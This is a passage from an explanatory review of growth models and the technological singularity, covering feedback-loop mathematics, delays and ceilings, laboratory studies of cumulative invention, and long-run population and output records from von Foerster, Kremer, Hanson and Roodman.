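If both technologies are 1 per cent higher, both improve 1.1 per cent faster. This shared multiplier of 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, and it must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. The same rule applies to larger networks, although their technologies may have to rise in unequal proportions to share a multiplier.

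Eigenvalues also appear, with a different meaning, in older models of how industries supply one another. In the input-output models that Sandberg reviews, each industry needs fixed amounts of the others' products, and reinvesting all output produces exponential growth at a rate set by the largest eigenvalue. A higher eigenvalue means a higher growth rate, but the rate stays constant over time. Dense links between industries are therefore not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

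Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply the network approach to research sectors that raise one another's productivity. Automation strengthens a technological loop, in which progress in one sector helps research in others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors produces a singularity within six years, though the date depends on the calibration. The result shows that a small amount of automation outside software can have a large effect when the loops connect.

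For the same reason, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers several loops separately before combining them. It gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements. The combined chance is higher because AI progress can draw on all of the loops. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of advanced AI, likewise conclude that automating research alone might not transform growth. They are more confident that fully automating production would, because machines that build more machines remove the limit set by human labour.

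A feedback loop can also run through several organisations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which sharing improvements can make a research community self-amplifying even when no single member is. Hanson's point that gains spread through an economy therefore counts against one firm racing ahead, but not against the whole economy accelerating.

### Loops take time

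These equations let each improvement help with the next one at once, like the continuous version of TAP. Ord's correction is to count the trips round the loop and record the generation time of each. If trip n takes a time Tₙ and adds a gain ΔAₙ, there is a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

1. the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum;
2. the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

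If the trip times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many trips finish by some date and carry A past every level. Both conditions are necessary, however easily one is met. If the times have no finite sum, only a finite number of trips can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains have a finite sum, A can never rise above a certain level.

| Time for trip n, in years | What happens to A on trip n | Singularity? |
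|---|---|---|
| 1 | It rises by A² | No |
| 1/n | It is multiplied by 2^A | No |
| 1/n^1.01 | It rises by 1/n | Yes, after about 101 years |
| 1/2ⁿ | It rises by 1/2ⁿ | No, since the gains add up to 1 |

For the pair of technologies, suppose each trip takes one unit of time, so that X rises by X^1.1 per step instead of continuously. X then reaches 47 at t = 5, compared with 1,024 in the continuous version. At t = 10, where the continuous version diverges, it has reached about 7,900, and at t = 20 about 500 billion. Growth is still super-exponential, since X doubles in the first step and more than triples in the eleventh. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the fixed generation time of one unit rules out a singularity.

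In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research. In their model, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of λ/β during each delay. If that ratio is 1.4 and the delay is a year, the number of digits in A grows by about 40 per cent a year. A never becomes infinite, though no economy could follow such a curve for long.

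Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which every doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, meets both of Ord's conditions. All the doublings fit into four years, but the twentieth would have to take about two minutes, including making the new chips. Sandberg sets out a fuller version in which money buys artificial researchers, who speed up the fall in the price of computing. If spending in the first year adds as many researchers as there were people to begin with, the equations diverge after about 4.5 years. Cutting the spending to a tenth delays this to 11 years, and to a hundredth, 21 years.

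The roboticist Hans Moravec found that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if speed doesn't double with each one. If the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first and the first generation takes two years, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total has no limit. The speed requirement is surprisingly weak, but it has to hold forever, and Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to be able to approach zero. He estimates that the feedback loops in AI take anywhere from seconds, for redesigning the software around a model, to decades, for replacing the most advanced chip-making equipment. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the process, so their gains would probably soon run out.

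Even without delays, super-exponential growth doesn't have to end in a singularity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A × log A, which could arise if each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 10²⁰ at t = 3 but stays finite at all later times. Under dA/dt = A^1.1, A reaches only about 1,100 by t = 3 but diverges before t = 8. Kurzweil preferred A × log A growth because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

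These results limit what anyone can learn from a short record. If monthly growth goes from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and keeps rising by ten points a month, A stays finite at every date, though the first three months may look like the start of a singularity. Li and colleagues also calculated how long it takes to distinguish acceleration from steady growth when improvements arrive at random. For improvements of 10 per cent each, a power-law exponent of 1.39 and a 5 per cent error level, their formula gives roughly 29 improvements, by which time A has grown about sixteenfold. They assume an observer who sees every improvement and knows the starting rate, so a real observer would probably need more.

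### Bottlenecks and ceilings

The strength of a feedback loop can also change as a technology advances. Suppose an AI system relies on two processes, one needing 10 units of computing and the other 1, and AI helps researchers improve only the larger one. The speed of improvement is proportional to that process's efficiency raised to the power 0.6, as with X, and also to the overall efficiency of the system. Cunningham and colleagues add up computing requirements in this way to explain a "growth spurt", and the exponents used here produce one from beginning to end.

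| Cost of the improving process | Total cost | Overall efficiency (start = 1) | Growth rate of efficiency (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Almost 0 | 1 | 11 | Almost 0 |

Growth speeds up at first because the improving process accounts for most of the cost. As that process gets cheaper, the other one makes up a growing share of the cost, so further savings matter less. Acceleration ends after a 3.3-fold gain, and progress on the improving process alone can't take the total gain past 11-fold. A loop strength above 1 today therefore doesn't imply that acceleration will last.

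Computing power for experiments, training data and human judgement can be bottlenecks in the same way if AI cannot substitute for them. But Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still be explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to more tasks fast enough. A model of city growth in Sandberg's survey shows how demanding it can be to keep overcoming limits. In the model, a growing city avoids collapse by finding innovations that lift its resource limits, and it must find them more often as it grows. If wealth creation rises with population to the power 1.2, a city ten times as large must find them about 1.6 times as often.

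A ceiling on the technology itself can slow weakly self-reinforcing growth long before the technology gets close to that ceiling. One simple way to include a ceiling K is to multiply the power law by 1 − A/K, so that progress stops when A reaches K. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate peaks when A reaches (r−1)/r of the ceiling. With r = 2, the growth rate rises until A is halfway to the ceiling, but with r = 1.1 it starts to fall at one-eleventh. If r is 1 or less, the growth rate falls from the beginning.

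Jafari and colleagues derive ceilings from electrical power, cooling, memory and data transfer speed. Such limits can rule out infinite capability, but some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time until a system makes an error, counted here in tasks. As reliability rises from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent, the average rises from 100 tasks to 1,000, and at 100 per cent it is infinite. The system is then perfect at those tasks, which may be quite narrow.

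If generation time has a minimum, growth would continue, but its rate would stop rising once that minimum was reached. Suppose each trip around the feedback loop improves a technology by 10 per cent, and the time per trip falls from six months to one month and then stays there. The doubling time drops from 3.6 years to about seven months. Growth is super-exponential during the change and exponential afterwards, until a ceiling slows it. Ord considers this sequence plausible for AI, and it would be a change of growth regime without a singularity.

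### What a finite burst could achieve

A loop can have large effects even if it doesn't last. Suppose Y stops improving for good at t = 5, when X and Y both stand at 1,024. X's growth rate falls from then on, but because Y is frozen at such a high level, X still reaches about 57,000 at t = 10. If Y had been frozen at 1 from the beginning, X would have reached 56. Five units of mutual improvement have made X about a thousand times higher, even though the loop was broken for half of the period.

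Growth can also become much faster without a research loop. Sandberg describes a model by Hanson in which machines replace human workers, and the economy doubles in months instead of years, even though technological progress doesn't speed up as the economy grows. Part of the reason is that people can manufacture machines to meet demand, whereas new human workers take years to grow up.

Ord makes a similar point about research. If AI made progress ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed constant, the progress curve would keep its original shape, with no singularity or continuing acceleration. Each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress, and institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

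## Experiments and simulations of cumulative invention

Researchers can use laboratory experiments and computer simulations to observe how inventions accumulate, rather than assuming a feedback loop of a given strength. The sudden advances in these studies are jumps above trend, which are much more common than a growth rate that keeps rising.

### Circuits that grow from one gate

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) had a computer invent logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. The computer started with one component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step it picked up to 12 components at random, wired them together and compared the results with a fixed list of 87 needs, such as adding two numbers or checking whether they are equal. It kept a circuit that came closer to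 meeting a need than any existing one, or that did an existing circuit's job with fewer components. Every circuit it kept could then serve as a component in later ones.

Within 250,000 steps, some runs produced a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers. With a shorter list of needs, chosen with addition in mind, the simulation produced an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. Luck alone could not have produced that adder, because more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs.

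The computer succeeded because simpler needs served as stepping stones. To add binary numbers on paper, one works column by column, adding two digits and whatever was carried from the column before. A circuit that handles one column is called a full adder. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the short list of needs, the computer failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps, because nothing caused it to keep the parts that a larger adder requires. A need could help before any circuit met it. In some runs the two-digit adder arrived before the full adder, because partly successful attempts at the full adder were already useful components. The computer made less progress when the intermediate needs were unrelated, random functions of the same size.

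This result qualifies the TAP equation, in which any group of items has some chance of yielding something new. In the circuit simulation, combination led to complex technology only where intermediate products were in demand, and the researchers had written that demand into the list. Real inventors can often sell their intermediate products, but some steps toward a given invention may have no market.

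Progress came in clusters. Soon after the computer found a circuit for "or", which outputs 1 if either input is 1, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. Old circuits also went out of use in clusters. When the computer found a better circuit, it replaced the old one in every design that used it. Any component that no remaining design used became obsolete, and its own parts could then become obsolete too. Most of these avalanches of obsolescence were small and a few were large, in a pattern close to a power law. Arthur and Polak read this as a sign of self-organised criticality, the condition of a sandpile on which one more grain may shift a few others or start a landslide. The evidence for this is weak because the network stayed too small to show the pattern over a wide range of sizes. The avalanches do show that better technology can reduce the number of technologies in use,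 so that number is a poor measure of progress.

New circuits, such as a better adder, gave the computer more parts to work with but did not make its next search any faster. It tested a limited number of combinations per step, however many components it had. This limit resembles the one in Weitzman's argument about the capacity to test ideas.

### Tweaks and leaps in programming contests

*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) uses an unusually detailed record of people choosing what to try next. The software company MathWorks ran 19 contests between 1998 and 2012, which drew 47,967 entries. Each contest lasted a week and set one problem too hard to solve exactly in that time. An entry's score depended mainly on the quality of its solutions and how fast its code ran. The code and score of each entry became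 public, so anyone could copy the leading program, alter it and submit the result. On average, the best entry in a contest scored 40 times better than the first.

Miu and colleagues measured how much code each entry shared with the current leading entry. They called an entry a tweak if it made a small change to the leading entry, and a leap if it was very different.

| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
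| Among all entries | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Among entries that took the lead | 16 | 1 |
| Average gain when an entry took the lead (normalised score) | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |

A tweak was therefore between five and eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. About 6 per cent of all entries took the lead, which works out at roughly 8 per cent of tweaks and just over 1 per cent of leaps if every entry counts as one or the other. But a successful leap gained about 11 times as much as a successful tweak. There were 16 successful tweaks for each successful leap, and those tweaks together gained 0.0048, so tweaks account for around three-fifths of the total improvement and leaps for the rest.

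That split is only approximate, because gains of both kinds varied enormously around their averages. It also treats the two as independent, although many tweaks refined an earlier leap and could not have existed without it. The same people sometimes made both. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) found in data from the contests that progress came mainly from entrants who switched between copying and innovating, more than from pure innovators or habitual copiers.

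Copying let the contestants as a group combine more ideas than any one of them looked at. Nine in ten entries took their code from five or fewer recent programs, but the lines in the average program had first appeared in 49 different entries, and successful programs contained the work of about 19 people. Copying also reduced variety, because contestants converged on similar programs. Scores stayed flat for a while and then jumped, but improvement did not speed up as the contests went on. After the first day or two, the leading program drew on so many people's work that it was difficult to beat.

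### How much should a group share?

Losing variety can hinder progress if the next advance needs two ideas that developed separately. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this with 144 students in groups of six, who played a computer game about finding a remedy for a virus. Players started with six ingredients and mixed three at a time. Most mixtures only earned a score, but a few also unlocked a new ingredient. The new ingredients lay along two paths, A and B, and from the fourth level onwards a player could advance only by combining the third ingredient of path A with the third of path B.

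In twelve groups, all six players saw one another's results after every trial. The other twelve groups were each split into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's results for the first 36 of the 72 trials. After that, individual players visited other pairs for three trials at a time.

| Groups that found | Fully connected (of 12) | Partially connected (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
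| Third ingredient on path A | 6 | 11 |
| Third ingredient on path B | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them. The sample was only 24 groups, but if seven successes fell among them at random, all seven would land in the partially connected half only about once in 440 times. The fully connected groups did better early on because good mixtures spread at once. But this put all their members on the same path, and switching to the other meant accepting lower scores for a while. These groups reached their best mixture after 35 trials on average. Separation did not guarantee variety, since in three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all the pairs had happened to choose the same path.

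Derex and Boyd built the need for both paths into the game, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real technologies have that structure. Learning a new mixture was also easy, whereas small isolated groups outside the laboratory can lose skills. Derex and Boyd therefore expected a middle degree of connection to work best, and *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) reached that conclusion about population fragmentation. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, describes a possible real case. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, use 32 medicinal plants, but no one in the study knew all of them, and knowledge passes only intermittently between camps.

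### Knowing what to try

Researchers later asked why people find working combinations when so many combinations are possible. Even with ten items, a player who can combine up to three at a time, repeats included, has 285 options. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) gave 1,243 people about ten minutes to combine items. Participants started with six items and could discover up to 178 more. Some saw pictures of familiar things such as stones and logs, while others saw abstract symbols, but the same combinations worked in both versions. Within each version, about a third of the participants worked alone and the rest worked in groups of six whose members could look at one another's discoveries.

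Groups that saw the pictures found about 1.7 times as many different items as groups that saw the symbols, according to the fitted statistical model. Groups that saw the symbols found no more than computer programs that combined items at random. Participants who saw the pictures tended to try items with similar meanings after a combination worked, but not after one failed.

Yaman and colleagues also simulated the feedback over many generations. Simulated people used successful recipes to learn which items were alike, chose their next attempts based on this knowledge and passed it to their offspring. Populations that could learn this way and copy the most successful person accumulated roughly twice as many items as populations that could only copy. Unlike in the circuit simulation, discoveries improved the search itself. Copying gave people more recipes to learn from, and learning improved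 their guesses.

Their paper calls the result an acceleration, meaning only that one population gets further than another in the same time. A population's growth rate can fall throughout and still be higher than the other's. Populations with only one of the two abilities soon levelled off, as the number of possible combinations outgrew their capacity to search them. The human experiment was too short for new inventions to add to the knowledge that helped participants invent, which they had acquired before it began.

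People can also pass on techniques that don't work. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment in which participants worked on a problem for several trials and then left instructions for the next person. Costly solutions that had no effect could develop and survive because they were cognitively appealing, which may help to explain practices such as bloodletting. The number of techniques can therefore grow even when the number of useful ones does not.

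### Uneven growth and accelerating growth

Bursts of invention can look like the start of an acceleration. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, offered a model that keeps the two apart. They simulated a population of fixed size that gains tools in three ways:

- **Lucky leaps** are rare, unpredictable inventions, such as the first fishing net. They arrive at a constant average rate, however many tools people already have.
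- **Toolkits** are the inventions that a leap makes useful or suggests, such as weights to sink the net, or a similar net for catching animals on land.
- **Combinations** join a new leap to tools that already exist.

A simplified version shows how much depends on which of these apply. In it, people find every possible tool at once, every combination is useful and nobody forgets anything.

| What people can invent | Tools after 5 leaps | After 10 | After 20 | Average growth |
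|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaps only | 5 | 10 | 20 | Linear |
| Leaps, each with a toolkit of ten | 55 | 110 | 220 | Linear |
| Leaps and pairs of leaps | 15 | 55 | 210 | Polynomial |
| Leaps, each of which also combines with every earlier leap and combination | 31 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | Exponential |

With toolkits, each leap adds 11 tools, and the number then stays constant until the next leap. Growth is therefore very uneven, but over a long period it is linear on average. In the last row, each leap doubles the stock. Leaps occurred about once every five steps in one set of runs, so the doubling time would stay near five steps, which is self-reinforcement only in the weak sense.

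Growth was faster than exponential in a variant where a combination could itself be groundbreaking and acquire its own toolkit and combinations. The rate of leaps then rose with the number of tools, whereas it was fixed in the other versions. In some runs, this growth started in bursts and became smooth as tools accumulated. Whether growth looks bursty or smooth therefore doesn't show whether it is accelerating. Testing for acceleration requires averaging over many bursts and checking whether the growth rate itself is rising. Short records are unreliable for this, because Kolodny and colleagues found that the same process could look stepped over a few hundred time steps and smooth over many thousands.

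People in the model can also lose tools, and the fewer people know a tool, the more easily it disappears. If they lose a leap, they lose everything that depended on it. They soon reinvent a lost net weight, because people with nets still want one, but they can recover a lost net only through another lucky leap. Over a wide range of settings, losses eventually balance inventions, and the number of tools settles at a level that depends on population size. With leaps alone, doubling the population doubles the rate of invention and halves each tool's chance of disappearing, so this level quadruples. The level also depends on how knowledge is distributed. A population of 100 in which ten people know every tool and the others know half of them keeps about as many tools as an undivided population of fewer than 75.

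A change of environment can make the number of tools crash at any population size, because people stop using tools that no longer help them. Crashes are worst where the environment rarely changes, since people there have built up tools that suit only one set of conditions. People whose environment changes often accumulate more tools that work in several conditions.

Kolodny and colleagues chose their model's rates and compared only the general shape of its curves with the archaeological record, so the match shows only that such a process could have produced that record. A follow-up paper, *Game-Changing Innovations*, concedes that waiting for leaps probably explains small, frequent bursts better than major upheavals, and proposes that some innovations change the conditions of cultural evolution. A way of recording knowledge, for instance, would reduce losses and raise the level at which the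 number of tools settles. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* suggests contact between populations as another cause, and notes that people moved materials over 100 kilometres only sporadically in the Middle Palaeolithic but regularly in the Upper Palaeolithic. Either cause could produce an abrupt rise without sustained acceleration.

### Limits built into the designs

None of the studies with human participants could have detected a growth rate that keeps rising, even if cumulative invention tends to produce one.

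| Study | Length | What there was to find |
|---|---|---|
| Miu and colleagues | One week per contest | Better programs for one set problem |
| Derex and Boyd | 72 trials of 25 seconds | 16 new ingredients |
| Yaman and colleagues | About ten minutes | 178 new items |

A player who found all 16 ingredients would go from 6 to 22, less than two doublings. A player who found all 178 items would go from 6 to 184, just under five doublings. Exponential and super-exponential curves can be hard to tell apart over so few doublings, and any curve has to flatten once most of the items have been found. The design causes that flattening, so it isn't evidence that real technology runs out of possibilities.

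Fixed goals remove another source of growth, the new needs that inventions create. Cars created a demand for petrol stations and traffic lights, but a program in a MathWorks contest could only become better at the set problem. Miu and colleagues note that the contests ruled out new kinds of function, which they suggest may explain why variety fell in the contests while human culture as a whole has become so diverse. The circuit simulation ran for far longer than any human experiment, but its list of needs was also fixed in advance.

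Short experiments also leave no time for inventions to feed more people, pay for more research or produce better tools for inventors. Simulations could include these loops but often omit them for simplicity. Kolodny and colleagues held the population constant while acknowledging that new tools might increase it. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) simulates players of the discovery game Little Alchemy 2 to find good rules for sharing discoveries. Each player can discover at most one element per step, so the total found by a fixed number of players can grow at most linearly, whatever rules they follow.

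A fairer test would keep the number of inventors fixed, set no limit on what they can discover, and let their discoveries make later trials faster, cheaper or better chosen. Experiments in which AI systems do AI research come closer to this, because a discovery can improve the systems doing the research.

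## Long-run records of population, output and productivity

Laboratory experiments are too short to show whether a growth rate keeps rising, but estimates of world population go back thousands of years. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a hyperbola fitted to 24 of these estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve has a finite-time singularity on Friday 13 November 2026. Later writers have also searched the same records for changes in growth regime.

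The three had a reason for expecting the growth rate to rise. Crowded animals compete for food, so their numbers usually grow more slowly as they multiply. People communicate and can cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. The best fit to the data was

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until late 2026)^0.99

Under the formula, each doubling of the population takes about half the time remaining before the date at which population becomes infinite. The formula's typical error was 7 per cent, and the date was uncertain by about five and a half years. The formula gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, not far from an independent guess of 125,000. But it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

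In October 2026, a month before the date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite. The table compares the formula with the population figures Kremer compiled from standard sources for *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth over the next decade | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
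| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | | |

The growth rate stopped following the formula in the 1970s, but the population was already larger than predicted, so it took longer to fall below the prediction. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above the prediction in 1994. For 2020, the formula gives almost 27 billion people, but the actual population was less than 8 billion. The shortfall came from falling fertility, not famine. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

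### Kremer: more people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not explain how a larger population comes to grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in four steps:

1. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α is below 1. More people on the same land produce more in total but less each.
2. When income per person is above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back to that level. Each level of technology therefore supports a particular population, proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is 2/3, technology that is 10 per cent better supports 33 per cent more people.
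3. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result. The growth rate of technology is therefore g × p, where g measures how inventive each person is.
4. Together these make the growth rate of population g/(1−α) × p.

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast, which produces von Foerster's hyperbola. This feedback can continue even if ideas get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the number of inventors still rises with technology, and the population growth rate is proportional to p^(2/3), where p is population.

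To test the model, Kremer compared population at the start of each of 37 periods since one million BC with its growth rate during that period. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero, as the model predicts. He got similar results using only the period after 200 BC and using figures from three other historians.

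A good fit to the population record doesn't show that people are part of the feedback loop, since technology might speed up its own progress without them. Kremer calculated that this alternative would match the record if the growth rate of technology rose with roughly the cube of its level. He rejected it because technology had about doubled since the Second World War, which should have made it grow eight times as fast, and its growth had not sped up by anywhere near that much.

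### The isolated regions

One of Kremer's tests uses the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea level and cut most contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small, nearby Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when contact resumed around 1500. Kremer set the model to match the Old World's population density and used it to calculate the densities of the other regions.

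| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Levels of technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the probability of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

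Those odds assume that nothing else favoured the larger regions, but the regions also differed in climate and in the crops and animals available to domesticate. Five cases are too few to separate these influences from population. The match in densities is also fragile, because the setting that reproduces the Old World's density in 1500 makes the same equation predict an infinite population there around 1573. Kremer acknowledged that this setting implies a stronger effect of population than his regressions do, and he suggested several causes, including too low an estimate of the population in 10,000 BC. The ranking of the regions is better evidence than the density figures, since it favours a link between size and invention and is hard to explain if technology advances at the same pace everywhere.

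### Hanson: a sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) found a few long periods of steady growth in the same records of accelerating growth. Hanson modelled 54 estimates of world output since two million BC both as a sum of four exponential curves and as a blend of three, in which an adjustable constant sets how abruptly each curve takes over from the last.

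| Mode | Doubling time, four added | Became dominant | Doubling time, three blended | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A new mode of growth can raise the growth rate of the whole economy without any part of it speeding up. Suppose an old economy of size 100 doubles every 900 years, and a new one of size 1 inside it doubles every 15 years.

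| Year | Old economy | New economy | Growth of the total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.12% |
| 50 | 104 | 10 | 0.48% |
| 100 | 108 | 102 | 2.3% |
| 150 | 112 | 1,024 | 4.2% |

The total growth rate rises about 35-fold in 150 years and then levels off. Someone who saw only the first century might think growth was approaching a singularity.

Hanson's curves miss the data by less than 2 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But each of his models has eight adjustable constants, far more than a hyperbola, so some of the closer fit is automatic. Another weakness is that Hanson couldn't say what the unnamed mode was. He thought it appeared only because the change to industry was too gradual for a model that simply adds modes together, so he preferred the blended version.

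Hanson then asked what would happen if another mode arrived and sped up growth by as much as earlier ones had. In the blended model, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of a later version gives a doubling time of days. Two or three past transitions are a very small sample for such a forecast. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* draws a more modest conclusion from Hanson's approach, that steady growth today does not rule out a faster mode later.

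### One curve or several?

Kremer and Hanson disagree about what a past discontinuity was. In Kremer's model, the same feedback loop operates throughout, and the Industrial Revolution is when growth became fast enough to notice. He thinks models with sudden breaks undervalue inventions such as the wheel and the plough by treating them as part of a long stagnation. For Hanson, farming and industry were new growth regimes, each with its own constant rate. The two views can be combined, since Hanson suggests that a larger economy may have more chances to discover the next regime.

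Kremer's model predicts that the growth rate rose throughout the farming era, while Hanson's predicts that it stayed level. Kremer's own table can support either prediction, depending on where the comparison starts.

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 to 170 | 0.037% |
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 5 to 170 | 0.071% |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 170 to 545 | 0.073% |

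Kremer starts in 10,000 BC and finds that the population growth rate later doubled. If the comparison starts in 5000 BC, when farming was spreading, the rate hardly changes for 6,600 years, even though the population grew about a hundredfold. The population doubled every 950 to 985 years, which is close to Hanson's figures for farming. Kremer's simplest equation fits both the period from 5000 BC to AD 1 and the period after it only if each person had about one-fifteenth as much effect on growth in the second period as in the first. His regression does not reveal this because all these growth rates are so small compared with modern ones that large relative errors in them barely affect the fit.

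This favours Hanson only if the figures can be trusted. Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* argues that the early data are too weak to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. In Kremer's appendix, one source gives a population of 7 million for 4000 BC and another gives 86.5 million. Estimates for around AD 1 range from 133 million to 300 million. The population then grew by 0.044 per cent a year until 1000 in his main series, but by 0.003 per cent a year in the series that starts from 300 million, which would be a near standstill after millennia of faster growth.

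Fewer of the estimates are independent than it seems. Much of the early population data comes from a single 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that the economist Angus Maddison's work, a leading source on historical output, draws heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500. The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, estimated early incomes from population growth. Any match between population and output in these periods therefore partly reflects how the series were made.

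One of Hanson's two early population figures for the hunting era is also unreliable. The figure, half a million people, comes from a 1984 paper that multiplied an inhabited area by a population density. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, repeated the multiplication and got 9.65 million. That is more than the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, so if the area and density were right, the population did not grow steadily between the two dates. The density may well have been wrong too, in which case nobody knows how fast the hunting population grew.

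Discarding the doubtful figures doesn't settle the argument. The slow growth of the first millennium AD is one of the main pieces of evidence against a smooth acceleration, so leaving it out weakens Hanson's case as well as Kremer's. A reply in the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity* concedes that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to add much. It also objects that curves are usually compared without a model of how errors arise. Without one, a modeller can call every departure from a curve an error, so any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, can be said to fit the data.

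### How sudden was the Industrial Revolution?

Records of the last few centuries are better, and they show a change spread over several generations. *Hyperbolic growth* uses De Long's estimates to list how long each doubling of world output took.

| Doubling completed in | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 years |
| 1570 | 600 years |
| 1765 | 200 years |
| 1860 | 100 years |
| 1900 | 40 years |
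| 1940 | 40 years |
| 1960 | 20 years |
| 1975 | 15 years |
| 1995 | 20 years |

The doubling time had already fallen to a third of its previous length by 1765, before steam power had spread far. It then fell by more than nine-tenths over the next two centuries. Growth in income per person also sped up gradually. Kremer puts it at 0.5 per cent a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2 per cent at the end.

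Statistical tests for a break are inconclusive. Kremer found no significant break at 1800 in his full series, but found one when he left out the data after 1960. He thought inventors might have become more productive around 1800, either because of social changes or because a group of related inventions came together. In Hanson's blended model, farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour, while industry grew gradually because it and farming complemented each other. Hanson dates the point at which industry outweighs the older economy to 2020.

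World totals can address this question only roughly, because they combine the invention of new methods in a few countries with their later spread to others. They still rule out a change within a few years. The Industrial Revolution was a change of growth regime that was fast compared with the millennia before it but still took several generations.

### Roodman: letting chance into the curve

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a model of world output that specifies its errors:

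growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + a random shock

Here Y is output and s scales the feedback from it. The constant B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, and δ is steady losses or gains from outside. Shocks have lasting effects, so a plague that delays an invention by centuries also delays everything that depends on it. Without δ and the shocks, this is von Foerster's equation applied to output.

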